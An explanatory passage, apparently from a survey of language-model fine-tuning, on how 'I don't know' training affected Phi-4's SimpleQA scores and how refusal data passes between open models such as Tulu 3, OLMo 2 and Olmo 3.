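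The Phi-4 Technical Report states that "I don't know" training greatly reduced made-up answers on SimpleQA, because Phi-4 increasingly declined to answer. Yet the model's F1 score fell slightly, from 3.7 after fine-tuning to 3.0 in the final version. The report gives a hypothetical example to explain why. A model that answers every question, getting 6% right and 94% wrong, has an F1 of 6%. If it learns to refuse 94% of the questions and gets 3% right and 3% wrong, its F1 drops to about 5.6%, even though it gives far fewer wrong answers. SimpleQA also can't show much about over-refusal, since small models like Phi-4 know only 5% to 10% of the answers.

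### Data passed from one model to the next

Open developers reuse general fine-tuning data across base models. *Tulu 3* (2024) released a full recipe with its data and code. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI followed the practices of *Tulu 3* for a model family it had pretrained itself. OLMo 2's fine-tuning set had 939,000 examples, according to *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025). For the next generation, *Olmo 3* (2025) took 100,000 examples from an updated version of that mix as the base for its instruction-tuned model.

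Any refusals in such a mix pass to the next model with the rest of the data. Reusing them is reasonable for questions with missing information, because those labels suit every model. The ordinary answers need more care. *Olmo 3* describes replacing responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. The new responses are probably more accurate, but they may also contain more facts that the trained model doesn't know. Becker and colleagues' experiment with unknown claims suggests that training on such facts could weaken the effect of old refusals whose labels are still correct.

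Abbas and colleagues used a newer model, Qwen-3-32B, to rescore the public fine-tuning examples they had inherited, and discarded nearly half. They scored the examples on qualities such as clarity and cultural fit, not on whether Fanar knew the facts in each response.

*GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a rare example of a closed developer using older models' data specifically to reduce made-up facts. OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on data from earlier models such as ChatGPT. In internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 at avoiding false claims about the world, and 29 points higher at avoiding claims that a supplied text didn't support. But GPT-4 was also a much more capable model, and the report doesn't specify whether the older data included refusals or which model's errors determined them. *Tulu 3* notes that most successful fine-tuned models come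 with little information about their data or training recipes, so the detailed accounts from Fanar, Meta and Microsoft may not be typical.
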